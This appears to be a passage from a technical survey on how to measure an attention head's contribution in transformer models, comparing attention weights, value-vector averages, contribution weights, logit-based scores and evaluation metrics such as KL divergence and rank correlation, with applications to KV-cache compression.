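Vector measures weight errors in all directions equally, although errors in some directions affect the model's output more than others. Under query A, replacing z with the mean-value proxy changes the direct effect on token P from 0.291 to 0.426, and replacing it with the latest value vector changes it to -1.5. Replacing z with zeros gives nearly the same relative error as the latest value vector (1 against 1.07), but the latest value vector's error in the direct effect is six times as large.

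The full test is to run the model with the proxy in place of the head output and compare its predictions with the original ones. Researchers usually report the rise in the model's loss, or the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which is zero only if they are identical:

KL = sum over tokens of P(token) × log(P(token) / P′(token))

P is the original distribution and P′ the one with the proxy. The KL divergence also detects changes that cancel in the average loss, such as a prediction that improves on one text and worsens on another. To put losses on a common scale, *SharedSAE* (2026) computes the share that a reconstruction recovers:

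recovered = (loss with a constant average − loss with the proxy) / (loss with a constant average − original loss)

Suppose the original loss is 3.00. Replacing the head's output with a constant average raises the loss to 3.40, while replacing it with the proxy raises it only to 3.10. The proxy avoids 0.30 of the 0.40 increase, so it recovers 75%. If the constant average raised the loss only to 3.001, this ratio would be mostly noise. The score can also mislead when other parts of the model compensate for changes to the head, since this self-repair can hide a poor proxy's errors.

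Accuracy is less sensitive than loss or KL divergence. In Huang's (2026) *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, GPT-2 small got 0% right on arithmetic and 99.5% right on copying a word sequence. No intervention can lower an accuracy of 0%, and on the copying task the model can lose a lot of confidence and still give the same answers. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the correct answer, which changes in both cases.

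Vector similarity and the loss gap, the increase in loss from substitution, can also diverge. At 19 points during the training of three Pythia models, Adler and colleagues replaced head outputs with averages that ignore word order, for the 1,000 most common token types. The substitution left the loss almost unchanged for roughly the first 100 training steps. Both the loss gap and the average cosine distance then rose. Later in training, the loss gap kept growing, but the cosine distance levelled off in the smallest model and fell somewhat in the two larger ones, so by that measure the averages were becoming slightly better substitutes in the larger models. Adler and colleagues explain that the models had come to rely on something the averages do not supply.

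Errors of equal size can do different damage depending on whether they change a vector's direction or its length. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, moved the stream vectors of Pythia-410M by a fixed distance, either by rotating or by rescaling them. The vectors were 15 to 25 long, and moving them by 5 raised the loss by 3.76 with rotation and by 0.70 with rescaling. But rotation lowered accuracy at choosing the right verb form for a subject by 1.6 points, while rescaling lowered it by 20.4. The pattern differed in models with RMS normalisation.

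Errors in the length of a head's output can affect the loss. Normalisation removes much of a change in the length of the whole stream vector, but a head's output is only one term in that vector.

### Ranking heads

For the second task, the usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. It ranks the heads by proxy score and by true score, then correlates the two rankings, giving 1 for the same order and -1 for the reverse. Because it uses only the order of the scores and not their size, it cannot show whether a proxy would work as a substitute for the true value. It also gives every part of the ranking equal weight, although researchers are mostly interested in the top heads.

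Two measures that rank all pairs of heads similarly can still disagree about the highest-scoring pairs. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) compares two measures of how strongly an earlier head in GPT-2 small can feed a later one. The composition score multiplies the two heads' weight matrices and measures the size of the product relative to the sizes of the matrices. The projection kernel measures how much the directions the earlier head writes to overlap with those the later head reads from, regardless of the size of the weights. For the link from a head's output to a later head's queries, the two measures have a rank correlation of 0.885 over all 9,504 pairs. Among pairs in the top 3% of either measure, the correlation is -0.251.

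Part of this drop comes from the selection. If you roll two fair dice and keep only the rolls with at least one six, the two numbers have a correlation of -0.59, even though the dice are independent. Choosing pairs that are high on either measure has the same effect, so the negative value does not show that the measures oppose each other. They do select different pairs, though, since many of the pairs in the top 3% by composition score alone have a low projection kernel. Neither measure is the truth here, but a proxy with a correlation of 0.885 to the truth could fail in the same way.

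Counting the overlap between the two top lists avoids the selection problem. Two random lists of k heads out of n share k²/n heads on average. Huang compared a correct ablation with a common bug that zeroes a slice of the attention layer's output after the output matrix has mixed the heads. The two methods' top five lists shared no heads. With 144 heads, two random lists of five would also share none 84% of the time, so the faulty method did no better than chance. The correlation over all heads was also close to zero, at 0.057.

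Overlap treats missing the most important head the same as missing the fifth. It can also change by chance when heads near the cutoff have almost equal effects. It helps to report how much of the true effect the proxy's chosen heads account for. *HydraHead* (2026), which selects heads that need full attention, relies on the selected group as a whole because backup heads make individual ranks noisy.

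Pooling heads from all layers can make a poor proxy look good. Suppose a proxy scores three heads in an early layer 1, 2 and 3, and three heads in a late layer 11, 12 and 13. Their true contributions, in the same order, are 3, 2 and 1 in the early layer and 13, 12 and 11 in the late one. The proxy ranks the heads exactly backwards within each layer, but the rank correlation over all six is +0.54. The correlation is positive only because the late heads have both higher scores and larger contributions, a difference that the layer number alone would also predict. This can happen in practice because the residual stream typically grows with depth, and many measures of size may grow with it.

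Researchers can check for this by computing a correlation within each layer. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) does so to compare how consistently a head appears in retrained models with the damage from removing it. The correlations were small and noisy, and they changed with depth. Noise is hard to avoid because each layer has so few heads. With the 12 heads in a layer of GPT-2 small, two unrelated scores often have a correlation of 0.3 in either direction. A partial correlation uses all the heads at once while removing the linear effect of layer number. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses one to test a score for choosing the layer at which to intervene in a model. The relation remained, with a partial correlation of 0.51.

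### Noise in the truth and random head sets

A low correlation may mean that the proxy is poor or that the experiment measured the truth badly. Split-half reliability helps to tell which. The researcher divides the texts into halves, measures every head's effect on each half, and correlates the two sets of results. Basavaraj and Kumar did this for an intervention that removes the part of a head's output along the current position's value vector, one head at a time. With 64 documents in each half, the reliability of the effect on the loss was 0.80 in GPT-2, 0.42 in Pythia-160M and 0.53 in Pythia-410M. The cosine they used as a proxy had a reliability above 0.99 in all three models.

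Noise in either quantity lowers the correlation one can observe:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of the proxy × reliability of the truth)

In Pythia-160M the square root of the reliability is 0.645, so even a perfect proxy would reach a correlation of only about 0.65 on half the texts. Basavaraj and Kumar observed a correlation of 0.149 and divided it by 0.645 to get 0.23. This probably corrects too much, because they averaged both halves before computing the 0.149, and the average is more reliable than either half. The Spearman-Brown formula, which *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses in a study of unstable answers, estimates the reliability of the full data as 2r / (1 + r). This raises the reliability from 0.42 to 0.59 and lowers the corrected correlation to about 0.19. With either correction the proxy is weak in this model, and noise does not explain most of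 the shortfall. Such corrections need a fair amount of data, and *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) treats its own correction as a rough indication because it rests on nine examples.

A measurement can be reliable without being valid. In Huang's copying task, ablation ranked all 144 heads almost identically on two halves of the data, with a correlation of 0.974. But both halves came from the same generator of word sequences, and an ablation that measured the wrong thing could be just as repeatable.

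A repeatable effect also doesn't show that the chosen heads are special, since removing any five heads may do some damage. Huang selected the five heads with the largest effects on one half of the data and tested them on the other half. Removing them one at a time lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average. The average was 0.029 for 1,000 random sets of five heads and 0.051 for 1,000 random sets drawn from the same layers as the chosen five. No set of either kind matched the chosen five. Matching by layer mattered because four of the five were in the first two layers, where any head might have had a large effect.

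The five heads seemed to matter more for copying than for arithmetic, by 0.139, but 7.8% of the random sets showed at least as large a difference. In a repeat with more examples, 27.4% did. On this evidence, the heads matter for copying, but Huang could not show that their effect is specific to copying.

### Comparing several proxies on the same data

A correlation of 0.6 in one study and 0.8 in another may differ because the studies used different models, texts or heads. Comparing proxies therefore requires testing them on the same cases. *HeadQ* (Ruiz Williams, 2026) does this for KV cache compression, which stores keys and values with fewer bits and so introduces small errors. The paper tests which measure of those errors best predicts the damage, using the same layers, heads, texts and positions for every measure within each of six models.

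For values, the exact damage follows from the formula for z. If compression changes each value vector v_i by e_i, the head output changes by a_1 e_1 + … + a_t e_t. The squared length of this change is

a_1² ‖e_1‖² + … + a_t² ‖e_t‖² + cross terms

The cross terms tend to cancel if the errors on different tokens are unrelated. What remains weights each token's squared error by its squared attention weight. Under query A of the toy head, an error on the second token therefore counts 49 times as much as an equal error on the fourth. Ruiz Williams compared four proxies with the exact squared error of the output in Qwen2:

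| Proxy for the damage | Rank correlation with the exact output error |
|---|---|
| Squared errors weighted by squared attention weight | 0.984 |
| Error on the most attended token only | 0.746 |
| Squared errors weighted by attention weight | 0.636 |
| Unweighted squared errors | 0.492 |

For keys, an error shifts the scores s_i before the softmax. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the attention weights unchanged, so a key can have a large error that does no harm. If δ_i is the shift in score i and δ̄ is the average shift, weighted by attention, a suitable proxy is

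a_1 (δ_1 − δ̄)² + … + a_t (δ_t − δ̄)²

In GPT-2, this proxy had a rank correlation of 0.995 with the KL divergence between the original and changed attention weights, compared with 0.329 for the plain squared error of the keys. The figures were 0.997 and 0.376 in Mistral 7B, and 0.696 and 0.031 in Pythia-160M, the weakest case. Compression errors in Pythia-160M often changed which token received the most attention, and the formula holds only for small changes.

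The two winning proxies had an advantage because both come from an approximation to the quantity they were scored against. Their high correlations mainly confirm that the approximation holds. The failure of plain squared error is more informative, and a direct comparison of two compression methods supports that result. In Qwen2-0.5B, the method with the smaller key error (0.082 against 0.137) had nearly three times the output error of the other.

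An error in a head's attention or output does not necessarily change the model's answer, so Ruiz Williams also ran a substitution test that compared errors of the same total size. In GPT-2, value errors that changed the head's output produced a KL divergence of about 0.011 in the next-token probabilities, while random errors produced about 0.0002. The test covered one predicted token at a time, and the rank correlations have no confidence intervals.

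## Do attention weights show how much a head contributes?

Attention weights alone don't show how much a head contributes, because the head's output, a_1 v_1 + … + a_t v_t, also depends on the value vectors, and the weights contain no information about the length or direction of those vectors. Attention weights are still the oldest proxy for a head's contribution, and researchers often assume that a heavily attended token matters a great deal to the output. In the toy head under query B, the sink has 97 times the weight of the second token, but its value vector is only a fortieth as long as the second token's, so it contributes just 2.4 times as much.

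Attention weights are even less suited to comparing heads, because they sum to one in every head at every position. The toy head's weights have the same sum under queries A and B, although its output is about 20 times as long under A. Researchers can instead compare how much weight each head puts on a chosen word or passage, which does vary between heads. But two heads with identical weights may still write vectors of different lengths, or in opposite directions, because their value matrices and output blocks differ.

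### Multiplying weights by vector lengths

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, corrected for length. They moved the output block inside the sum, which makes the head write

W_O^h z = a_1 f_1 + … + a_t f_t,  where f_i = W_O^h v_i

and they measured each token's contribution by the length of its term, a_i ‖f_i‖.

They tried this on BERT with 992 passages from Wikipedia. Clark and colleagues had found in 2019 that BERT's heads put large weights on punctuation and on the marker that separates two passages, yet changing the weight on the marker hardly affected the model's predictions. These tokens contributed little when measured by vector length. The more weight the marker received, the shorter its vector tended to be, with a rank correlation of -0.69. The correlation was -0.25 for commas and full stops and -0.06 for ordinary tokens. Rarer words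 also tended to have longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75), while a word's rarity was almost unrelated to its weight (0.06).

In a second experiment, Kobayashi and colleagues used each measure to guess which German word corresponds to which English word in a German-to-English translation system, and compared the guesses with human answers. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with lengths, averaged over five trained copies of the system. Length was less dependable for choosing a head. The head with the largest average length had an error rate of about 25% in four of the copies and 77.5% in the fifth. These figures are for matching the German word to the English word the system had just read. When the researchers matched it to the word the system was about to produce, the error rate for the head with the largest average length was 87%.

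### Contribution weights

Lengths still ignore direction. Two long terms that point opposite ways cancel each other, but both score highly. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore measure how far each term extends along the head write o:

c_i = o · (a_i f_i) / ‖o‖²

The terms a_i f_i add up to o, so the contribution weights add up to o · o / ‖o‖², which is 1. Unlike attention weights they can be negative, when a token pushes against the output. They also split into three factors:

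c_i = a_i × (‖f_i‖ / ‖o‖) × cos(o, f_i)

An attention weight equals the contribution weight only when the other two factors multiply to 1. They are far from 1 in the toy head under query B, using the output block from before, which turns (z_1, z_2) into (0.1 z_1, 3 z_2, 0):

| Token | Attention weight | Length of its term | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sink) | 0.97 | 0.0097 | 0.122 |
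| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0040 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.0600 | 1.655 |
| 4 (most recent) | 0.01 | 0.0300 | -0.827 |

The block stretches the second dimension, where the contributions of tokens 3 and 4 point in opposite directions. Token 3 contributes 166% of the output's length, and token 4 cancels half of that. The sink receives 97% of the attention but contributes 12% of the length. All these contributions are tiny in absolute terms, since the whole output is only 0.033 long.

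To compare heads, Cunningham and Muça Cirone replace o with the summed write of all heads in the layer. The contribution weights then add up to 1 across all tokens and heads, and one head's total is its share of the layer's output. Suppose a second head in the toy head's layer writes (0.719, 0.7, 0). The toy head's share is then 29% under query A and 3% under query B, a difference that attention weights cannot show. But the share is a poor measure of a head's effect on the model's answer. A write that is a tenth as long as the rest of the layer's output, and at right angles to it, has a share of about 1% even if its direction determines the next word.

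Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested the measure by removing tokens. In each layer, they scored every token in every head by its average contribution at later positions, ignoring the sign. They then set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-scoring tokens to zero and recorded how much worse the model predicted the text. If a measure is good, removing the top tokens should make predictions much worse, and removing the bottom ones should have little effect. On mathematics problems, contribution weights beat attention weights and two length-based measures at every removal rate in Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. Adding direction brought the largest improvement. The test scored individual tokens, so it doesn't show that the measure ranks whole heads correctly.

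It also protected sink tokens from removal. In a separate test without this protection, removing the most attended tokens made the models collapse at once, while removing those with the highest contribution weights damaged them gradually. The researchers conclude that sinks receive high attention weights without being critical tokens. But their test judges a token by the damage its removal does, and by that standard sinks are critical. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token receives 0.708 of the attention on average but has a contribution weight of 0.142, which seems to understate how much the model depends on it. Shrinking the first token's value vector in layers 2 to 30 made the model's predictions steadily worse in another of their experiments, which also suggests that the model depends on this token.

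They attribute this to the sink's vector pointing slightly away from the others, with a cosine of about -0.2, so that it cancels part of the combined contribution from many tiny weights on other tokens. As a result, a head's output is shortest at an intermediate sink weight, which they found to be significantly below 1. That weight depends on the vectors. If the sink's vector is half as long as the average of the others, their formula puts the minimum at a weight of 0.76, where the output is 19% shorter than at a weight of 1. If it is only a fifth as long, the minimum is at 0.93 and the output is 7% shorter.

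For tokens after the first, attention weights alone account for 45% of the variance in Llama-3.1-8B's contribution weights. Multiplying them by length raises this to 58%, and multiplying them by the cosine instead raises it to 83%. For the first token, attention weights account for only 8%.

### Are the most attended tokens the closest to the output?

Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, studied how well the largest weights pick out the largest contributions. They took the N most attended tokens, added up their contributions y_i = a_i v_i to get a sum s, and measured how far every token's contribution lies from s. They defined two scores:

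precision = N / (number of contributions no farther from s than the farthest selected one)

recall = (number of selected contributions closer to s than every unselected one) / N

If N is 8 and two unselected contributions also lie within the first distance, precision is 8/10, or 0.8. If six of the eight selected contributions are closer than any unselected one, recall is 6/8, or 0.75.

Expanding the distance shows how these scores relate to contribution weights:

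‖y_i − s‖² / ‖s‖² = 1 − 2 (s · y_i) / ‖s‖² + ‖y_i‖² / ‖s‖²

The middle term is twice the token's contribution weight, computed with s instead of the head write. When each contribution is short compared with the sum, the last term has little effect, and the tokens closest to s are those with the largest contribution weights. When N = 1, the sum is the selected token's own contribution, so both scores are perfect by definition. Random sets of tokens have the same advantage, so they are a fair comparison.

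Across five Llama, Gemma and Mistral models, the most attended tokens scored higher than random sets, especially for N below 16. Precision was still fairly low, because many tokens near the sum had received little attention. Mudarisov and colleagues also proved lower bounds on both scores, based on the number of selected and unselected pairs that could be in the wrong order, but for most values of N these bounds are too loose to predict the measured scores.

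Excluding the sink made the largest difference. With N = 16 in Llama-3.2-1B, the harmonic mean of precision and recall was about 0.6 without the sink and about 0.15 with it. The gap was widest for N between 8 and 32, a range that many pruning methods use. Large weights are therefore a moderately good guide to which tokens shape the output when the sink is excluded. These results were measured before the output matrix, and around the sum for the selected tokens rather than the full head output.

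The researchers also sorted heads by which token usually had the largest a_i ‖v_i‖, the attention weight times the length of the value vector. In Llama-3.2-1B, this was the sink token in about 60% of heads, even though its value vector is short. In Llama-2-7B, it was neither the sink nor the current token in about 70% of heads. When the researchers used these types to choose which heads to remove, simpler rules sometimes worked better.

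### Scoring heads by what they write towards the answer

None of the measures so far depends on the model's answer. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) introduced one that does: LOCOS, a score for finding heads that retrieve a fact from a long text. The usual test of retrieval hides a sentence, the "needle", in unrelated text and asks a question about it. The model can copy the answer word for word in simple versions of this test, but in NoLiMa, the benchmark used in the paper, it has to work from the needle's meaning.

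A head may attend to one word and write towards another. In an illustration by Gema and colleagues, the correct answer is "Yuki". One head puts 0.30 of its weight on "Eiffel Tower" but writes nothing in the direction of "Yuki". Another puts only 0.08 on "Eiffel Tower" and raises the logit of "Yuki" by 1.3. Ranking the heads by these attention weights would put the first above the second, although only the second contributes to the correct answer.

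LOCOS applies direct logit attribution to each attended token separately. If u_y is the unembedding vector of the correct answer token y, then token i contributes

φ_i = u_y · (a_i f_i)

which leaves out the scale and gains of the final normalisation. For a needle of m tokens in a context of n tokens, the score is

S = (sum of φ_i in the needle) − m / (n − m) × (sum of φ_i elsewhere)

averaged over all steps at which the model produces a correct answer token. In a worked example, a needle of 12 tokens in a context of 3,000 adds 4.7 to the answer's logit and the rest of the text adds 58.3. Scaled down to 12 tokens, the rest comes to 0.23, so S is about 4.5.

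This head gets over 90% of its direct effect on the answer from outside the needle, yet it still scores highly. The subtraction is meant to cancel a head's general tendency to favour a token regardless of where it attends. LOCOS therefore estimates how much the head contributes by attending to the needle, rather than its whole direct effect.

Gema and colleagues tested three Qwen3 models, two Gemma-3 models and OLMo-3.1-32B. They disabled the highest-scoring heads and graded the answers to 800 new questions with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words shared with the correct answer. Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 with all heads enabled. The main comparison was with an earlier score that credits a head when its most attended token lies in the needle and matches the word the model produces.

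| How the 50 heads were chosen | ROUGE-L of Qwen3-8B with the heads disabled |
|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.000 |
| Same contrast, attention weights only | 0.148 |
| Token matching, scored on word-for-word retrieval | 0.292 |
| Token matching, scored on NoLiMa | 0.337 |

Disabling up to 50 random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. Disabling just the top five LOCOS heads lowered it to 0.321, while disabling the top five heads from either token-matching list did not lower it.

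The second row separates two causes of the improvement. On the same task, using attention weights alone, comparing the needle with the rest of the text instead of matching tokens lowered the score from 0.337 to 0.148. Also including the heads' outputs lowered it to zero. In this model, slightly more than half of the gain over token matching came from using the weights better.

The advantage of including the write varied between models. Disabling 50 heads lowered Qwen3-32B's score to 0.077 with LOCOS but only to 0.346 with the weights-only version. The two were about equal in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. In Gemma-3-27B, disabling 20 heads lowered the score more with weights alone (0.118) than with LOCOS (0.369). LOCOS was still more reliable, since it brought the score close to zero in five of the six models by 50 heads and to 0.077 in the sixth.

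Gema and colleagues disabled heads by replacing each one's query with its average query. This makes a head attend with little regard to content, much like attending equally to every position, but the head still writes to the residual stream. The experiment therefore measures the effect of losing selective attention rather than the effect of losing the head's entire output.

One objection is that disabling any heads that raise the answer's logit would lower it, whether or not those heads retrieve anything. Gema and colleagues tested this by disabling the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as raising the answer's logit mainly from text outside the needle, and the models did about as well as before. But a head can also score negatively by lowering the answer's logit when it reads the needle, so this control only partly answers the objection. Results on other tasks are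 better evidence. Disabling the top 50 heads in Qwen3-8B barely affected arithmetic and the recall of facts from training, but accuracy on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions about long texts, fell from 0.55 to 0.08. In the Gemma-3 and OLMo models, however, disabling the token-matching heads reduced MuSiQue performance more than disabling the LOCOS heads did.

Gema and colleagues also worked out when attention weights would be enough. If u_y · f_i is the same for every token, a head's score is that constant times the contrast in its attention weights. But the constant can differ between heads, and it is negative for a head that suppresses the answer, so weights would rank heads correctly only if the constant were also similar across heads.

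LOCOS measures only a head's direct effect, so it misses heads whose output becomes useful after later layers process it. The researchers compared LOCOS with activation patching, in which they copied one head's activation from a run with the needle into a run without it and measured the change in the answer. The two methods' top-ten lists shared two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. Two random lists would share about 0.1 heads on average, so the methods agree more than by chance, but a high LOCOS score is weak evidence that a particular head matters by itself.

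### Pointing and writing

In *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured attention and output separately in models that process several images at once. They gave four models from the InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL families a set of images and a question about the one that shows a particular thing, such as a zebra. A "pointer" head puts more attention on the correct image than on any other. To find "writer" heads, the researchers trained a small network on each head's output z to pick the correct image out of 1,200.

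The best pointer heads picked the right image about 90% of the time, compared with 18% for guessing. The best writer heads were right 47% to 60% of the time on their harder task. The two top-100 lists shared between 35 and 47 heads. Each model has 1,152 heads, so two random lists of 100 would share about nine. Pointing and writing are clearly related, but more than half of the top 100 pointer heads are not among the top 100 writer heads.

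Park and colleagues then set groups of up to 30 heads to zero while the models read the question. Removing heads on both lists lowered accuracy most consistently. Removing heads that only pointed had a smaller and less regular effect, though the heads on both lists may have been stronger pointers, which would account for part of the difference. Removing heads that only wrote was hardly different from removing random ones. Output-based measures can therefore also mislead, because a trained network can find information in a head's output that the rest of the model never uses. Even the median head's output identified the right image 8% to 10% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for guessing. LOCOS avoids this problem by measuring only the direction that raises the answer's logit, but it misses indirect effects.

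### What attention weights are good for

A small weight is more informative than a large one. A token's term in the head write cannot be longer than its weight multiplied by the longest f_i, so a token with almost no weight adds almost nothing in absolute terms. Attention weights also identify the positions a head draws on, which the head output alone does not show. (The vector at a position may already contain information that earlier heads moved there, so the position is not always the original source.)

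Attention weights also take less information to compute than the alternatives. They require only queries and keys, while LOCOS requires the value vectors, the output matrix, the correct answer and the location of the needle. Inference software can therefore use the weights, or an estimate of them, to decide which value vectors to fetch. Fast attention routines don't return the weights, but a researcher studying short texts can get them with little extra computation.

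A single head's attention weights can be very good at locating relevant material, even though attention weights are a poor guide to which heads pass the information on. Park and colleagues used one pointer head to find the relevant image among ten in a new benchmark, and it succeeded 79% to 84% of the time, depending on the model. CLIP and SigLIP, two systems trained to match images with text, succeeded 57% and 65% of the time. The comparison favours the head, which has access to the model's detailed representation of each image and to all the text up to the words that identify the right one.

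One head's weights can also stand in for those of other heads. *ProxyAttn* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) found that in long texts, the heads in a layer tend to attend to the same tokens and differ mainly in how widely they spread their attention. The overlap was low in the first layer, high in later ones, and still substantial after the researchers removed the attention sinks.

ProxyAttn speeds up prefill by averaging the queries and keys of a group of heads to make one proxy head, whose weights rank the blocks of text. A quick calculation with the last few queries estimates how many blocks each real head needs, and each head then runs normal attention on that many of the top-ranked blocks. In Llama-3.1-8B, one proxy head per layer was enough for all 32 heads. On RULER, a set of long-text tasks, the model averaged 90.2 while skipping 69% of the blocks, compared with 89.5 for full attention.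 Qwen2.5-7B needed about four proxy heads and lost 0.6 points. Llama-3.1-70B lost more, falling from 65.0 to 62.2 on texts of 128,000 tokens, but processed the prompt twice as fast.

The proxy head only selects which blocks of tokens the real heads read. Each real head still computes its own attention weights within those blocks, applies them to its value vectors and multiplies the result by its own block of the output matrix. If 32 heads attend to much the same tokens, their attention weights cannot show which head contributes most to the answer.

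## When does the average value vector match the head's output?

Attention weights leave out the value vectors. The mean-value proxy leaves out the weights instead, and replaces the head output z with the plain average of the n value vectors in the context:

v̄ = (v_1 + … + v_n) / n

This average costs very little. When a new token arrives, software can update it with

new average = old average + (v_n − old average) / n

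so it doesn't have to read the cache again. For Llama-3.1-8B, the averages for all layers take about 66 kilobytes, compared with 17 gigabytes for the cache of a long context.

### The error is a covariance

The head output and the average are both weighted sums of the same vectors. The head uses the weights a_i, and the average uses 1/n for every token. Subtracting one from the other gives

z − v̄ = (a_1 − 1/n) v_1 + … + (a_n − 1/n) v_n

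Both sets of weights sum to one, so the differences a_i − 1/n sum to zero. We can therefore subtract the same vector from every v_i without changing the result. Subtracting v̄ gives

z − v̄ = sum of (a_i − 1/n)(v_i − v̄) = n × Cov(a, v)

Cov(a, v) is the covariance between weights and values, which is the average over positions of the product of their deviations from their means. Because the values are vectors, the covariance is also a vector, with one entry per dimension.

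The formula is exact, so it gives the conditions under which the proxy works. The error is zero if the head attends equally to every position or if all the value vectors are identical. If both the attention weights and the value vectors vary, the error is still zero as long as the two are uncorrelated across positions. The proxy fails when the head gives extra weight to unusual value vectors.

In the toy head under query A, the second token has 0.45 more weight than an even share, and its value is 2.975 above the average in the first dimension. Multiplying these two numbers gives 1.34, which is three-quarters of the error in that dimension. Under query B, the extra weight falls on the sink, whose value is close to zero, so the average value vector is much longer than the head's output.

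Attention sinks also cause this problem in real models. Suppose a head puts a share w of its weight on a sink whose value vector is zero and spreads the rest evenly over the other tokens of a long text. The average value vector then points in the same direction as the head's output but is 1/(1 − w) times as long. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the first token in Llama-3.1-8B receives 0.708 of the attention on average. With w = 0.708, the average value vector would be 3.4 times as long as the output.

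### How large can the error be?

If R is the distance from v̄ to the farthest value vector, then

‖z − v̄‖ ≤ R × (|a_1 − 1/n| + … + |a_n − 1/n|)

*OpenAttention* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this bound that holds for any substitute weights. The sum in brackets is 0 when attention is spread evenly and close to 2 when a single token in a long text gets all the weight.

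A second bound uses the typical spread of the values. Let σ_v be the root mean square distance of the value vectors from v̄, and let

N = 1 / (a_1² + … + a_n²)

N is the effective number of attended tokens. A head that spreads its weight evenly over 100 tokens and ignores the rest has N = 100. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

‖z − v̄‖ ≤ σ_v × √(n/N − 1)

For the toy head under query A, the two bounds are 2.69 and 2.11, and the actual error is 1.79.

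In a text of 10,000 tokens, the proxy's error for a head with N = 100 could be almost 10 σ_v if the 100 attended tokens all share one value vector and the other 9,900 share another. But if the 100 tokens are effectively a random selection, their average value vector is close to that of the whole text, and the typical error is only about 0.1 σ_v. The attention weights could be the same in both cases, so a head that attends to few tokens may still be a good candidate for the proxy, and we can't tell from its weights alone.

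The relative error also depends on how much the value vectors have in common. If they share a large component, both z and v̄ contain it, so the same absolute error is smaller relative to z.

### The length of the average and the average of the lengths

The average length of a head's value vectors can overestimate the size of its output, because vectors that point in opposite directions cancel when averaged. For example, the values (3, 0) and (-3, 0) have an average length of 3, but their average is (0, 0).

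If the head attends equally to both tokens, its output is zero, which matches the average vector but not the average length of 3. If the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, the output is (2.4, 0). The average vector is still zero, but the average length is now fairly close to the output's length of 2.4. Neither average is therefore a reliable measure of the output's size.

The gap between them depends on the spread:

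‖v̄‖² = (average of ‖v_i‖²) − σ_v²

With 10,000 value vectors of equal length, all unrelated in direction, the average vector is typically only a hundredth as long as each of them. The average length isn't even an upper limit on the output. In the toy head it is 1.775, while the output under query A is 2.81 long, because the head attends mostly to the longest value. (Researchers also use value lengths to look for inactive heads, which is a separate task.)

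### Heads that attend almost evenly

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes a small model in which the first attention layer computes something close to an average. The researchers trained one- and two-layer transformers on random walks over a square grid. Each walk has 20 steps and must end at a specified point. The model sees up to eight moves and predicts the next one.

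The best prediction depends on where the walker is and how much time is left, but not on the order of the earlier moves. In the trained models, the first-layer head attended almost evenly to all moves so far. The vector it took from each position was close to the sum of a vector for the move's direction and a vector for its place in the sequence. The direction vectors for left and right pointed opposite ways, as did those for up and down.

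The average of these vectors is the walker's position divided by the number of steps. After the moves right, right, up and left, for example, the displacements sum to (1, 1), and their average is (0.25, 0.25). Opposite moves cancel, which is useful here because it removes exactly the detours that don't affect the prediction. Later layers can get the number of steps from the average of the sequence codes.

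The researchers subtracted the displacement part from one head's actual output and found that the remainder almost exactly matched the plain average of the sequence codes. They saw the same pattern of even attention in the other grid worlds and model sizes they tried. However, a task in which order doesn't matter suits averaging unusually well, and eight moves is a very short text.

Language models are closest to this pattern early in training. Adler and colleagues measured how attention varies between token types (entries in the vocabulary) in three Pythia models. At the start, a head's attention varied by a factor of only about 1.5, which is what random weights produce. By the end, it varied by more than a factor of 20. Early on, attention was also uncorrelated with the values, so both parts of the covariance formula imply that the average should be close to the head's output. This stopped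 being true as the models learned to use context.

### Averaging only the unread tokens

A head that attends strongly to a few tokens can still make use of the average if software reads those tokens exactly and averages only the rest. Ribar, Chelombiev and colleagues (2024), in *SparQ Attention*, introduced an early version of this method to speed up decoding. It works in three steps:

1. Find the largest entries of the query, read only the matching entries of every key, and use them to estimate the attention scores.
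2. Read the full keys and values of the k tokens with the highest estimates, and compute ordinary attention over them. Call the result y.
3. Estimate the share s of the total weight that these tokens hold, and return s y + (1 − s) v̄.

The average in the last step covers all the value vectors, including those the software has already read. Ribar and colleagues justified using this average by showing that value vectors within a text resemble one another. On a measure where random data would score 0, the value vectors of Llama 2 7B scored 0.256 along the sequence and 0 across layers and heads.

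If s is correct and u is the attention-weighted average of the unread tokens, the error is

z − estimate = (1 − s)(u − v̄)

The error of the average now counts only in proportion to the leftover weight. Reading just the most attended token is enough to show the difference in the toy head:

| Estimate of z | Relative error, query A | Relative error, query B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of all values | 0.64 | 6.7 |
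| Most attended token, rest dropped | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Most attended token and average of all values | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Most attended token and average of unread values | 0 | 0 |

The last row is exact only because the toy head gives its three unread tokens equal weights.

Llama 2 13B scored 74.9% on a question-answering task with SparQ, which read an eighth of the usual data, and 80.8% with full attention. This result doesn't separate the effect of the average from the effect of choosing good tokens. In a test on Llama 2 7B, results were better with the average than without it, provided the estimate of s used a suitable scaling.

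### One virtual token for the rest

Yu and colleagues replace the unread tokens, which they call the tail, with one virtual token whose key and value are the averages of the tail's keys and values. If the tail has M tokens with an average score of s̄, the virtual token gets the weight M × exp(s̄) before the softmax divides by the total. Software can compute s̄ from the average key alone, because a dot product with an average is the average of the dot products.

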